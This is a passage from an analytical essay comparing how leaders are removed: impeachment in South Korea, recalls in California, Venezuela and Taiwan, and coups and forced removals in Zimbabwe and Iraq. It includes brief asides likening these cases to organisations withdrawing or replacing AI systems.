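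In South Korea, a majority of the National Assembly must propose a motion to impeach the president, and two-thirds, or 200 of the 300 members, must approve it. The president then cannot use his powers until the Constitutional Court rules, according to the text of Article 65 printed by China Daily (2004). The prime minister acts for him until then. At least six of the court's nine justices must vote for removal. The court can impose no penalty beyond removal, but prosecutors may still charge him for the same conduct. If the court removes him, the country must hold a presidential election within 60 days, as JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025) explains.

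Countries differ most over suspension and succession. An American president keeps all his powers while the Senate tries him. Brazil suspends its president for up to 180 days, but only once the Senate has voted to open the trial. In 1960 South Korea adopted a rule that suspends a president as soon as the legislature impeaches him, and few countries have copied it. Suspension stops a president from using his office to obstruct his own trial, but it also lets a large enough majority suspend a president who has done little wrong. In 2004 the Assembly impeached Roh Moo-hyun over minor breaches of election law, among other charges. The court found them too slight to justify removal, and he got his powers back after 63 days.

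Of the 69 presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that address succession after a removal, 51 require a new election soon afterward. Under the others, including those of the United States and Brazil, a deputy or another official completes the term.

### From the decree to the vote

Yoon was a conservative, but his liberal opponents controlled the Assembly. They had blocked his legislation, cut his budget in committee and introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials in his government. Late on 3 December 2024 he went on television, called them "anti-state forces" and declared martial law.

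Soldiers reached the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. The police closed the gates, so some lawmakers climbed over the walls. According to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the later judgment, the Constitutional Court found that Yoon had told commanders to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out before there were enough of them for a vote. But 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it about six hours after it began.

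The opposition parties filed an impeachment motion the next day. They had 192 seats, eight too few to pass it. When the vote came on 7 December, all but three members of Yoon's People Power Party stayed away, and the motion failed because too few members voted. The party's leaders wanted to manage his departure themselves. They announced that he had promised to step down, and a party committee proposed that he leave in February or March.

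On 12 December Yoon vowed to "fight to the end". The leader of his party, whom Yoon had wanted to arrest on the night of the decree, then backed impeachment. Two days later the Assembly voted again and impeached Yoon by 204 to 85, four votes more than the motion needed. Twelve members of Yoon's own party voted for it, according to *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

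### The acting presidents

Under the usual reading of the law, as described in The Asia Business Daily's *When Does President Yoon's Authority Suspension Begin If Impeachment Is Passed?*, Yoon's suspension took effect when his office received the Assembly's written resolution. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president that evening.

Only six of the court's nine seats were filled, so a single dissenting justice could have saved Yoon. The Assembly had chosen three justices for the empty seats, but Han refused to appoint them. On 27 December the Assembly impeached him too. A simple majority was enough because Han was a prime minister and not an elected president.

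The finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, then became acting president and acting prime minister while keeping his own ministry. He appointed two of the three justices. On 24 March the court reinstated Han, with only one of eight justices voting to remove him, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). But JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reports that four justices thought he had breached the constitution by refusing to make the appointments.

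Han resigned on 1 May to run for president. Choi was next in line, but he resigned the same day, minutes before the Assembly was due to vote on impeaching him. The education minister, Lee Ju-ho, took over until June.

### The arrest

Criminal investigators were meanwhile trying to question Yoon. Under Article 84 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (CYRILLA), a sitting president can be charged only with insurrection or treason. When Yoon ignored their summonses, the investigators obtained a warrant for his arrest. They went to his residence on 3 January 2025, but about 200 guards and soldiers blocked them. They arrested him on their second attempt, on 15 January.

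Almost three weeks after the Assembly's vote took away Yoon's presidential powers, his guards were still loyal to him and turned the investigators away. A ruler whose army was as loyal might have ignored the vote.

The arrest also provoked his supporters. When a Seoul court extended his detention, some of them stormed and damaged the courthouse, as Won (2025) recounts in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. A judge released him in March, so he was free when the Constitutional Court ruled on his presidency.

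### The ruling of 4 April

The court took 111 days to decide, longer than it had taken for Roh or for Park Geun-hye, whom it removed in 2017 after 91 days. In *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, Hong, a judge in Gwangju, sees an effort to balance speed and fairness, and notes that the court held 11 hearings and examined 16 witnesses. The court also faced a deadline, because two of its eight justices were due to retire on 18 April. With only six justices left, a single vote against removal would again have been enough to keep Yoon in office.

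All eight justices voted to remove Yoon. They held that the country had faced no emergency that could justify martial law and that he had not properly consulted his cabinet. They also found that he had unlawfully used soldiers and police against the Assembly, banned political activity, sent troops into the National Election Commission and tried to have former judges tracked.

Yoon argued that he had meant the decree only as a warning and that it had ended too quickly to do harm. The court replied that the Assembly had been able to end it only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police", for which Yoon could take no credit.

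The justices also weighed the harm to the country from removing a sitting president against the benefit of protecting the constitution, and concluded that the benefit was clearly greater. Sourbut described much the same comparison for AI systems, but the court did not have to ask whether the government could run without Yoon, because the government had been running without him since December.

The ruling took effect at 11:22am, and the presidential office lowered its flag about 20 minutes later. On 3 June voters elected Lee Jae Myung, the leader of the main opposition party, who took office the next day.

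Yoon is unlikely to return to power. Investigators arrested him again in July 2025. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). A separate seven-year sentence, for offences that included falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest, became final when the Supreme Court upheld it in July 2026, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

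### Why the removal succeeded

Yoon was poorly entrenched. He had been in office for two and a half years and had never controlled the Assembly. He tried to take control of the other institutions in one night and failed, so his opponents could still use every part of the ordinary procedure.

The opposition needed votes from Yoon's own party to impeach him. The first motion failed without them, and the second passed because 12 of the party's members supported it. Politicians seldom vote to remove a president from their own party, since they share his party label and may lose their seats when he falls. Yoon's defiant speech made the decision easier by ending their hope that he would leave quietly.

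On the night of the decree, soldiers had also failed to do what Yoon wanted. The special forces commander later told the Assembly that he had ordered his men not to enter the chamber and had ruled out live ammunition. He had reason to make himself look good, but his account fits the fact that the members were able to vote while armed troops were inside the building. If the troops had emptied the chamber, the Assembly could not have ended martial law that night and might not have met the following week to impeach Yoon. The soldiers' restraint made his removal possible, whereas in some other countries soldiers have removed the ruler themselves.

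To remove the president, the court needed enough justices as well as the willingness to rule against him. Choi appointed more justices after Han refused to. If Choi had also refused, the court could have removed Yoon only by a unanimous vote of its six justices.

### How often impeachment removes a president

A comparative study of presidential impeachment counted at least 210 proposals against 128 heads of state in 61 countries between 1990 and 2018, a period that ended before Yoon's removal. Legislatures voted to impeach in 22 cases. Ten heads of state lost office through impeachment, and nine more left before the process finished.

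On these figures, about one proposal in twenty leads to removal by impeachment. The rate understates how often serious attempts succeed, because many proposals are symbolic. A member of the US Congress can please supporters by filing a resolution that has no chance of passing, and members have done so against almost every recent president.

Nearly half of the impeachment proposals that win a vote in the legislature end in removal, but that rate greatly overstates the chance of removing an entrenched ruler. Legislators rarely go through with an impeachment they expect to lose, especially where the president can punish them for trying. Russia had 13 proposals in the 1990s and none from the time Vladimir Putin came to power until the count ended. Its later presidents therefore add no failures to the count, although impeachment was hardly a practical way to remove them. Most successes came in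 countries where the opposition controlled the legislature and some of the president's allies had deserted him.

The same problem affects the study's more reassuring finding that every country to remove a president by impeachment was a full democracy two years later. Removal may do democracy little harm, or it may succeed mainly where democratic institutions are already strong enough to survive it.

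### What the crisis cost

In January 2025 the Bank of Korea cut its growth forecast for the year from 1.9 per cent to between 1.6 and 1.7 per cent. It attributed about 0.2 percentage points of the cut to political uncertainty since the decree, which it expected to reduce mainly domestic spending, according to Inquirer's *South Korea's central bank slashes forecasts over political crisis*. In an economy that produces roughly $1.8 trillion a year, that would be a loss of a little under $4 billion.

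The bank made this estimate in the seventh week of the crisis, when nobody knew how long it would last. The bank also had to separate the effect of politics from other bad news. The Japan Times (2025) described an economy that was already weak and facing the threat of American tariffs. The economy had grown by 0.1 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, less than the 0.2 per cent economists had expected. Business Recorder's *Bank of Korea downgrades 2025 GDP forecast* (2025) adds that a plane crash on 29 December, the country's deadliest, affected growth in 2024.

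It is easy to blame the crisis for too much of the won's fall, most of which came before Yoon's decree. By mid-January the won was 10 per cent below its September peak against the dollar, but it had fallen only about 3 per cent since the decree, according to KEI's *Political Turbulence Clouds South Korea’s Economic Outlook*.

The recovery is just as hard to attribute. Output in the first half of 2025 was only 0.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, and growth picked up in the second half. *Korea's Recovery in a Fractured Global Economy*, from AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, attributes the improvement to political stability after the June election, government stimulus and strong exports of computer chips.

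The 0.2-point figure covers the whole crisis, not only Yoon's removal. The crisis began when he declared martial law and would have continued in some form if he had stayed. Investors might have been more alarmed if a president who had sent troops into the legislature had kept his job. Impeachment added months of waiting, but it also gave businesses a date by which the uncertainty would end.

### A substitute named in advance

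The suspension did stop some things. Kim writes that the crisis paralysed politics and high-level diplomacy just as a new American president was threatening tariffs. Han's first spell as acting president lasted 13 days. An acting president can sign papers and chair meetings, but foreign leaders have little reason to make a long-term deal with someone who may be gone in two weeks.

He was also a doubtful choice to stand in for Yoon, since he had been at the meeting where Yoon told ministers about martial law. In January 2026 a court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for his part in it, and an appeals court reduced the term to 15. According to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns ex-prime minister*, the Supreme Court sent the case back in November, ruling that prosecutors had not proved he meant to help Yoon before the declaration, but it left other findings against him in place. Under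 the law, he had taken over because of the office he held, with no check on whether he was fit to do so in this crisis.

The law also set the order of succession after Han, so when the Assembly suspended him, Choi took over the same day without a search or negotiation. The ministries kept their staff, budgets and legal powers. Police carried out warrants, courts sat, and the election commission that Yoon's troops had entered in December organised a national vote within 60 days of his removal.

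An institution that withdraws an AI system often has neither advantage. When Trump ordered the Pentagon to give up Claude, no rule determined which model would take over the next morning, and the department spent months testing candidates. An acting president can also manage with very little preparation because thousands of officials continue to do most of the work, whereas a replacement model has to do the work itself.

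## Recall: governors in California and presidents in Venezuela

In a recall, voters decide whether an elected official stays in office for the rest of the term, whereas removing Yoon required the votes of 200 legislators and then a court ruling that he had seriously breached the constitution. If enough voters sign a petition, the authorities must hold a recall vote. Californians recalled Governor Gray Davis in 2003 and kept Governor Gavin Newsom in 2021. Venezuela is one of the few countries where voters can recall a president. Hugo Chávez won his recall vote in 2004, and in 2016 the authorities halted an attempt to recall Nicolás Maduro before it reached a vote.

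### From petition to vote in California

California has had the recall since 1911. Organisers serve the official with a notice giving their reasons in at most 200 words, and the official may reply within the same limit, according to the California Secretary of State's *Procedures for Recalling State and Local Officials* (2024). Article II of the *California Constitution* provides that "sufficiency of reason is not reviewable", so a judge cannot stop a recall on the ground that the official has done nothing wrong. Other states, including Georgia, Kansas and Minnesota, do require a cause, according to *Recall Cause Requirements*, which Moylan (2021) presented to a committee of California's legislature.

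Once the secretary of state approves the petition's wording, the organisers have 160 days to collect signatures. To recall a governor they need signatures equal to 12 per cent of the votes cast at the last election for that office, with a minimum from each of five counties. County officials check the signatures, signers get 30 business days to withdraw theirs, and the state finance department estimates what the vote will cost. The secretary of state then certifies the petition, and the vote normally follows 60 to 80 days later. The governor keeps every power of the office until the result is official, unlike a South Korean president after impeachment.

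In 2003 and 2021, California voters decided on the same ballot whether to remove the governor and, separately, who should take over if the recall succeeded. Removal needed a majority, but the replacement needed only the most votes, and the governor could not stand as a candidate. A governor whom 49 per cent of voters wanted to keep could therefore lose the office to somebody with much less support. Josh Newman, a Democratic state senator who was recalled in 2018 and won his seat back in 2020, says his successor took it with 31 per cent of the vote (CBS News' *California Proposition 5 would change state recall elections. Here's what to know*).

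Newman then wrote Proposition 5, which removes the second question. Voters approved it in November 2026 by about 52 per cent to 48, with about 90 per cent of the vote counted (Wolffe, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*, 2026). If voters recall a governor early in the term, the lieutenant governor will serve until voters elect a new governor at a later statewide election. If the recall comes later in the term, the lieutenant governor will finish the term (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 5*, 2026).

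### Davis and Newsom

Davis, a Democrat, won re-election in November 2002 with 47 per cent of the vote. Many Californians blamed him for power cuts and a large budget deficit. The secretary of state approved a recall petition on 25 March 2003, and the organisers needed 897,158 valid signatures (California Secretary of State). Darrell Issa, a wealthy Republican congressman who wanted to be governor, put nearly $2 million into the campaign in May. CalMatters (2020) reports that this money paid for professional signature gatherers, and says that hiring them is the only effective way to get a measure onto the ballot in so large a state.

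By July the counties had verified 1.3 million signatures, according to PBS NewsHour's *California Governor Faces Historic Recall Election* (2003). Californians voted on 7 October, 196 days after the petition's approval. They removed Davis by 55.4 per cent to 44.6, according to Ballotpedia's *Gray Davis recall, Governor of California (2003)*, and chose the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger from 135 candidates. The secretary of state certified the result on 14 November, which allowed Schwarzenegger to take the oath (Los Angeles Times' *Official Certifies Recall Results*).

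Critics called the recall of Davis a re-run of an election he had won less than a year before. A legal commentary on FindLaw (2003) accepted that it largely was, but replied that the constitution does not define a good reason for a recall.

The petition against Newsom, also a Democrat, took much longer. The secretary of state approved it on 10 June 2020, and the organisers had about half the signatures they needed by the original November deadline. A judge gave them another 120 days because the pandemic had made it hard to collect signatures. That November, Newsom went to a dinner party at an expensive restaurant while telling other people to avoid gatherings. The organisers submitted about 1.7 million valid signatures, some 200,000 more than the law required.

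Californians voted on 14 September 2021, 461 days after the petition's approval, and kept Newsom by 61.9 per cent to 38.1. The leading replacement candidate, the radio host Larry Elder, won 48.4 per cent of the votes on the second question (California Secretary of State, *Statement of Vote Summary Pages*). That was only 3.6 million votes, because Democrats had urged their supporters to vote no and ignore the rest of the ballot. Almost 5.5 million people left the second question blank (Los Angeles Times (2021)). If Newsom had lost by 51 per cent to 49 on the same turnout, about 6.3 million people would have voted to keep him, and Elder could have replaced him with little more than half that number of votes.

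Newsom's share of the recall vote almost exactly matched his share in the 2018 election (CalMatters, 2021). Davis's share in the 2003 recall was within three points of his share in 2002. The campaigns seem to have had little net effect on support for either man. But Davis's opponents had split their votes among several candidates in 2002, and in 2003 they could all vote yes. A recall is therefore most dangerous to an official who took office without a majority.

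### What the votes cost, and how rarely they succeed

The public paid $200,241,680 for the vote that kept Newsom in office (CBS News' *'Substantial Cost To Taxpayers'*), or about $15.53 per ballot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California recall election cost $200 million, top elections official says* (2022). Election workers cost more than $81 million, and mailing a ballot to each of the state's 22 million voters cost $53.5 million. The two campaigns spent a further $100 million, according to Wolffe.

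The 2003 vote was cheaper. Officials estimated beforehand that it would cost $53 million to $66 million, or $6 to $7 per ballot cast, not adjusted for inflation.

US voters have only ever recalled two governors: Lynn Frazier of North Dakota in 1921, and Davis (KMAJ's *Newsom No Stranger to Recall Campaigns in California*). Two others survived recall votes: Scott Walker of Wisconsin in 2012, and Newsom. *Explaining the Rise of California Gubernatorial Recall Elections, 1913-2021* also counts four recall elections and two removals.

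Most recall attempts fail at the petition stage. The California Secretary of State lists 182 attempts against state officials since 1913, 57 of them against governors. Only 11 of the 182 collected enough signatures, and six officials lost their jobs. As with impeachment, few attempts reach the decisive vote, but about half of those that reach it succeed. Many of the failed attempts were hardly serious, since filing a notice costs little, while collecting a million signatures costs a great deal.

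### Who sets the date

An official facing recall has an interest in when the vote takes place, and in California Newsom's party controlled the timing. By June 2021 the recall was almost certain to reach the ballot, and some Democrats thought an early vote would help him as California reopened after the pandemic. The leaders of the legislature offered to pay for the election in advance and skip their 30-day review of its cost, so that the vote could be held in September rather than November (CalMatters (2021)). Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 152* (2021), which made this possible, on 28 June, three days before the secretary of state certified the petition against him.

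Democrats had added the cost review to the recall timetable in 2017 to protect Newman, a colleague, by delaying his recall. Four years later, they shortened the timetable to protect another colleague.

The officials who ran the recalls followed rules they could bend only a little, and a court was ready to overrule them. Newsom's lawyers missed the deadline for listing his party beside his name on the ballot, and a judge refused to let him add it later. In 2003 the secretary of state and lieutenant governor were both Democrats, so Davis's allies certified the petition and set the election date, but he still lost. Under Proposition 5, the secretary of state will perform the governor's duties in a recall of the governor, according to the California Legislature.

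### Venezuela in 2004

Venezuela's 1999 constitution, which Chávez had promoted, allows voters to recall any elected official who has served half their term. To force a vote, they need signatures from 20 per cent of registered voters. For a president to be removed, at least as many people must vote for removal as voted to elect him, and turnout must reach 25 per cent. The National Electoral Council, which runs the country's elections, added the condition that votes for removal must at least equal those against.

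Chávez's opponents delivered a first petition, with some three million signatures, on 20 August 2003, the day after he passed the halfway point of his term. The electoral council, where three of the five members usually sided with the government, rejected it because people had signed too early. The opposition collected signatures again and delivered about 3.4 million in December, when it needed 2.4 million. The council accepted only about 1.8 million at first. It set aside more than 800,000 others because one person seemed to have filled in the details for several signers, and it required those people to confirm their signatures in person. Enough of them did so in May 2004 for the opposition to pass the threshold by about 100,000.

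The vote took place on 15 August 2004, almost a year after the first petition. Chávez won with 59 per cent. His opponents alleged fraud, but observers from the Organization of American States and the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, endorsed the result.

Even with an honest count, the delay may have decided the outcome. Chávez later said that a poll in 2003 had shown he would lose an immediate vote. He used the following months to open clinics and literacy classes in poor districts, and a rising oil price helped him pay for them. The opposition was also badly divided, so he might have won an earlier vote anyway. But he had a year to recover, much of it because of the electoral council's decisions.

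Signing also carried a personal risk, which gave people reason to hesitate before signing the next petition. Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, published the signers' names on his website, and many government employees said they lost their jobs because they were on the list. Four economists later matched the names to household surveys and found that, after publication, signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

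### Venezuela in 2016

Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, faced a recall attempt during a severe economic crisis. His opponents had won control of the legislature in December 2015, and polls suggested that a large majority of voters wanted him gone. But the recall still had to go through the electoral council, which his allies controlled.

The council required a preliminary petition from 1 per cent of voters, or about 200,000 people, before the opposition could begin collecting signatures from the required 20 per cent. The opposition handed in about 1.8 million signatures on 2 May 2016. The council threw out some 600,000 and made the remaining signers confirm their identity with fingerprints, at a limited number of places over five days in June. About 400,000 did so. In September the council announced that the main collection would last three days in October, and that the opposition must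 reach 20 per cent in every state, not just nationally.

The timing of the vote mattered even more than the signatures. If voters removed a Venezuelan president during the first four years of a term, the country had to hold a new election. If they removed the president later, the vice-president, whom the president appoints, would serve out the term. Maduro's four years ended on 10 January 2017, and the electoral council said that a recall vote could take place only later that winter, when a successful recall would have made his own appointee president. In 2004, Chávez's opponents had got their recall vote four days before the same kind of deadline.

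Even a late vote never took place. On 20 October courts in several states ruled that the preliminary petition contained fraudulent signatures, and the council suspended the recall process six days before the main signature drive was due to start. Maduro remained in power until American forces captured him in January 2026.

The right to recall the president stayed in the constitution throughout, and his opponents very probably had the votes to use it. But the officials who counted the signatures, chose the dates and heard the complaints owed their positions to him or his party. They entrenched him by preventing the vote, so they did not have to rig it. Davis's fellow Democrats also administered the recall against him, but a court would have stopped them if they had invented a new requirement for each stage.

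### Taiwan in 2025

A recall can also fail without any obstruction. In 2025 Taiwanese civic groups, supported by the governing Democratic Progressive Party, tried and failed to remove 31 legislators of the opposition Kuomintang. The campaigners were angry that the Kuomintang and its allies had cut the government's budget and expanded the legislature's powers, and they accused the party of serving China's interests.

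Volunteers gathered signatures from at least a tenth of the voters in each of the 31 districts, although the Kuomintang had tightened the rules for petitions the previous December. To remove a legislator, the votes in favour then had to outnumber the votes against and equal at least a quarter of the district's eligible voters. Twenty-four legislators faced a vote on 26 July and seven more on 23 August, and all of them kept their seats. They did not control the electoral commission, and they won because more people voted to keep them than to remove them.

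The campaigners had organised well, but a petition needs only the angriest tenth of a district to sign. Everyone else can take part in the vote, including the legislator's own supporters and people who think an official should normally finish the term. In California, too, about 1.5 million signatures were enough to force a recall vote on Newsom, but his opponents would have needed over 6.4 million votes to remove him.

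### Dropping a supplier and recalling a governor

California's voters can dismiss a governor without proving anything against him, much as a customer can drop an AI supplier. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic but left the department free to choose another supplier. OpenAI also did not have to show that GPT-4o was faulty before retiring it.

Recalling a governor requires far more people to agree than withdrawing an AI system does. Trump ordered agencies to give up Claude in a single post, and OpenAI's managers could retire GPT-4o without asking its users. To remove Davis, about a million people had to sign a petition, and then almost five million had to vote for his recall in October. Public anger may fade before the vote, so a delay of a few months can help an incumbent a great deal. A company that loses confidence in a model can stop using it the same day, if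 the company can do the work without the model.

Although an AI supplier cannot set an election date, it may control information that its customer needs, as Fujitsu did with Horizon's audit records. The Post Office still did not need to prove a fault before ending the contract, but it had no replacement for Horizon, whereas Californians in 2003 chose Davis's replacement on the same ballot that removed him.

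## Removal by soldiers: Zimbabwe in 2017 and Iraq in 2003

Maduro's allies could halt a recall because they ran the electoral council, but an electoral council cannot stop a president's own soldiers or a foreign army from removing him. Zimbabwe's generals forced out Robert Mugabe in November 2017, a week after sending troops into the capital, and most of his government stayed on under his former deputy. In 2003 an American-led invasion drove Saddam Hussein from power in three weeks. The occupiers then dismissed his senior officials and dissolved his army, and within months they were fighting an insurgency.

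### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne introduced a list of coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have updated it since. They count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat a country's leader. They consider an attempt successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) reports more than 490 attempts since 1950, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successes up to 2024 from the same data, so about half have succeeded. The totals will change, because Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and plan substantial revisions.

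Coup attempts in Africa have recently succeeded more often than that. In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count 11 successful coups and five failed ones there between 2020 and early December 2025.

The success rates of coup attempts (one in two) and impeachment proposals (one in twenty) are not directly comparable, because a legislator can file a hopeless motion at no risk, while an officer who leads a failed coup may be shot. Most discontented officers presumably give up before they do anything open enough to count as an attempt. Attempts are also rare, with about one for every 25 years of a country's existence since 1950.

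Dictators still have more to fear from the people around them than from anyone else. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left by a constitutional route such as an election. Of the 303 whose fate he could establish, insiders removed 205 (68 per cent), popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, although some involved no soldiers, such as Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

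### Why officers wait for each other

A general who wants to remove a president needs other officers to join him, or at least keep their troops in barracks. Each officer is safe only if enough of the others do the same.

Suppose an officer who joins a coup expects a promotion if it succeeds and prison if it fails. He values the promotion at 1, prison at minus 4, and staying out at 0. If the coup succeeds with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) to him, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.8. If he puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, he will stay out even if he detests the president.

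The chance of success depends in turn on how many others join. If all the officers put that chance at 60 per cent, they all stay out, and a coup they all wanted fails. If something convinces them that the rest are about to move, they will all join, even though they want the coup no more than before.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh based his account of coups on interviews with participants in seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Tendi's *The Motivations and Dynamics of Zimbabwe's 2017 Military Coup* summarises his argument that officers side with whichever group they expect to win, whatever their politics. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They seize the television station to tell other soldiers that the president is finished. Generals have an added advantage because they can call a meeting of the men who command the troops.

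A coup attempt in Benin failed in December 2025. About a dozen plotters captured the national television station, broadcast from it and took the country's two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets and a regional force came to the government's aid. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, any officers who were still undecided concluded that the loyalists would win. The government regained full control within a day.

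### Mugabe's last two weeks

Mugabe had governed Zimbabwe since independence in 1980. By 2017 he was 93, and two groups in his party, ZANU-PF, were fighting over who would succeed him. One backed his wife, Grace, and the other backed Emmerson Mnangagwa, a vice-president who, like many of the generals, had fought in the 1970s war against white-minority rule. On 6 November Mugabe dismissed Mnangagwa, who fled the country.

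Constantino Chiwenga, the head of the armed forces, travelled to China. Two sources told Reuters that he asked the defence minister there not to interfere if he took temporary control of Zimbabwe, and that the minister agreed. Mugabe heard of the talks and ordered his police chief to detain Chiwenga at the airport. Reuters' *How 93-year-old Mugabe finally gave up ruling Zimbabwe* (2017) relies mostly on unnamed security sources for its account of what happened next. The police chief assembled about 100 police and intelligence agents. Chiwenga's supporters heard of the plan and sent several hundred soldiers and agents of their own, some disguised as baggage handlers, and the police backed down.

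On Monday 13 November Chiwenga called together the army commander, the acting head of the air force and dozens of commanders of important units. That afternoon he read reporters a statement warning that the military would "not hesitate to step in" to protect the revolution. Ninety senior officers stood with him, according to the University of Bath's *Anatomy of a non-coup*, so any officer watching could see how many of his colleagues had already taken a side.

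Accounts of that morning differ. A government official who said he was present told Reuters that the generals met Mugabe, asked him to promise not to purge them too, and got a lukewarm answer. Tendi, who interviewed senior officers, says that Mugabe refused to meet them and that this refusal set off the coup. In both accounts, the generals got no promise that they would keep their jobs.

On the night of Tuesday 14 November, a few hundred soldiers confined Mugabe to his house, took over the state broadcaster, seized the police armoury and disarmed the intelligence service. Others raided the homes of ministers close to Grace Mugabe. Early on Wednesday, Major General Sibusiso Moyo said on television that the president was safe, that the army was only after "criminals around him", and that this was not a military takeover.

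The army's takeover was plainly a coup. Under Zimbabwe's constitution only the president may deploy the armed forces, and Mugabe had not done so. But the African Union penalises coups, so the generals wanted him to leave in a way that looked legal. When Chiwenga came to see him on Thursday 16 November, Mugabe asked for a copy of the constitution and told the general to show him what it said. Chiwenga replied that the country faced a crisis that required military intervention. State media published photographs of the two men shaking hands.

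Mugabe refused to resign. On Friday the army let him preside at a university graduation, where he received polite applause. On Saturday huge crowds joined a march through Harare, organised by veterans of the independence war, to demand that he go. On Sunday 19 November ZANU-PF dismissed him as its leader and gave him less than 24 hours to resign the presidency or face impeachment (Reuters' *Zimbabwe Ruling Party Gives Robert Mugabe Less Than 24 Hours to Resign* (2017)). He was widely expected to resign in a televised speech that evening, but he did not.

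The deadline passed on Monday. On Tuesday 21 November parliament began impeachment proceedings but broke off to hear a letter from Mugabe announcing his resignation, and members cheered (Associated Press, 2017). He had been president or prime minister for 37 years and resigned seven days after the soldiers came. The party had already chosen Mnangagwa to replace him, and Mnangagwa took the oath on 24 November. Until then the remaining vice-president, Phelekezela Mphoko, was acting president, according to Military Wiki, an online encyclopedia.

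### How a long-serving ruler fell so fast

Mugabe seemed as entrenched as a ruler can be. Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still credibly threaten them from "established" autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Established autocrats usually lose office in ways other than a revolt by their allies. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and a foreign army overthrew Hussein.

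Mugabe had ruled long enough to be counted among them. But he had kept power by balancing groups of allies, and his generals had followers of their own. When he tried to arrest one of the generals, soldiers outnumbered the few police he could still rely on and prevented the arrest. A ruler's years in office are therefore a poor measure of how hard he will be to remove. It matters more whether anyone around him commands troops who would act without his permission.

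Tendi uses the case to argue against Singh. He thinks the officers joined because they believed Mugabe had betrayed the veterans of the independence war by promoting politicians who had not fought in it. On this view, Chiwenga's meeting on 13 November served as a vote of no confidence, as did the march that Saturday. Tendi also lists self-interested motives, including fear of dismissal or prosecution and Chiwenga's wish to govern.

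The two explanations are more compatible than Tendi allows. Officers who share a grievance can guess one another's views, which makes coordination easier. The officers he interviewed also had good reason to recall acting on principle, since people who join a side because it is winning are unlikely to say so afterwards.

### What changed in Zimbabwe

For about a week, the army took over policing and border control while the police and the intelligence service were out of action. After that, most things went back to how they had been.

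Mnangagwa's first cabinet kept most of Mugabe's ministers and left out those allied to Grace Mugabe, according to Scroll.in's *Zimbabwe President Emmerson Mnangagwa rewards military leaders and war veterans*. Senior officers and loyalists dominated the 22-member cabinet (DW's *Zimbabwe's new cabinet* (2017)). The general who had said on television that there was no takeover became foreign minister. The head of the air force became agriculture minister, and Chiwenga soon became a vice-president and defence minister. Campbell concluded in *Zimbabwe Cabinet Appointments Disappoint* that the appointments "signaled continuity, not change".

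The removal lasted. Mugabe died in 2019 without returning to office, and Mnangagwa won elections in 2018 and 2023. Other governments did little to object, and neither the African Union nor southern Africa's regional bloc formally censured the generals.

The 2017 coup removed Mugabe, which was all some people wanted, but it left the ruling party and the army stronger than before. Zimbabweans who wanted a different kind of government had marched in support of the coup and did not get one. The generals had no interest in dismantling the state because they were a large part of it.

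They falsely called the operation bloodless. At least one intelligence officer died, and soldiers told Tendi that they had killed two officers and some of the finance minister's bodyguards. Soldiers also beat or tortured other people they detained. The death toll was still very small for the forced removal of a head of state.

### Orders 1 and 2 in Iraq

American and allied troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. Hussein went into hiding, and American soldiers captured him in December. He never regained power, and an Iraqi court had him hanged in 2006.

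After Hussein's removal, the United States and its allies set up the Coalition Provisional Authority to govern Iraq, under the American diplomat Paul Bremer. His first formal act, on 16 May, was Order 1, which removed senior members of Hussein's Baath party from public jobs. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2003) said in the order that it wanted to prevent Baathists from returning to power. According to its memo *De-Ba'athification* (2003), the order dismissed everyone in the party's top four ranks and barred them from future public employment. Ordinary full members, the next rank down, could not hold a job in the top three levels of any ministry.

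An official quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that month estimated that the ban on the party's top four ranks could affect 15,000 to 30,000 people, though many had already disappeared. He conceded that the process would not be tidy but argued that doing nothing would be much riskier. Those affected included managers, doctors and university staff. Many had joined the party because they could not otherwise get promoted.

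Order 2, of 23 May, affected far more people. It dissolved the army, navy and air force, the defence and information ministries, the intelligence services, Hussein's bodyguards, the parliament and the national Olympic committee. The defence ministry alone had some 400,000 employees, according to a covering memo, evidently Bremer's, printed with the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003). The order released conscripts and dismissed everyone else with effect from 16 April, five weeks before it was issued.

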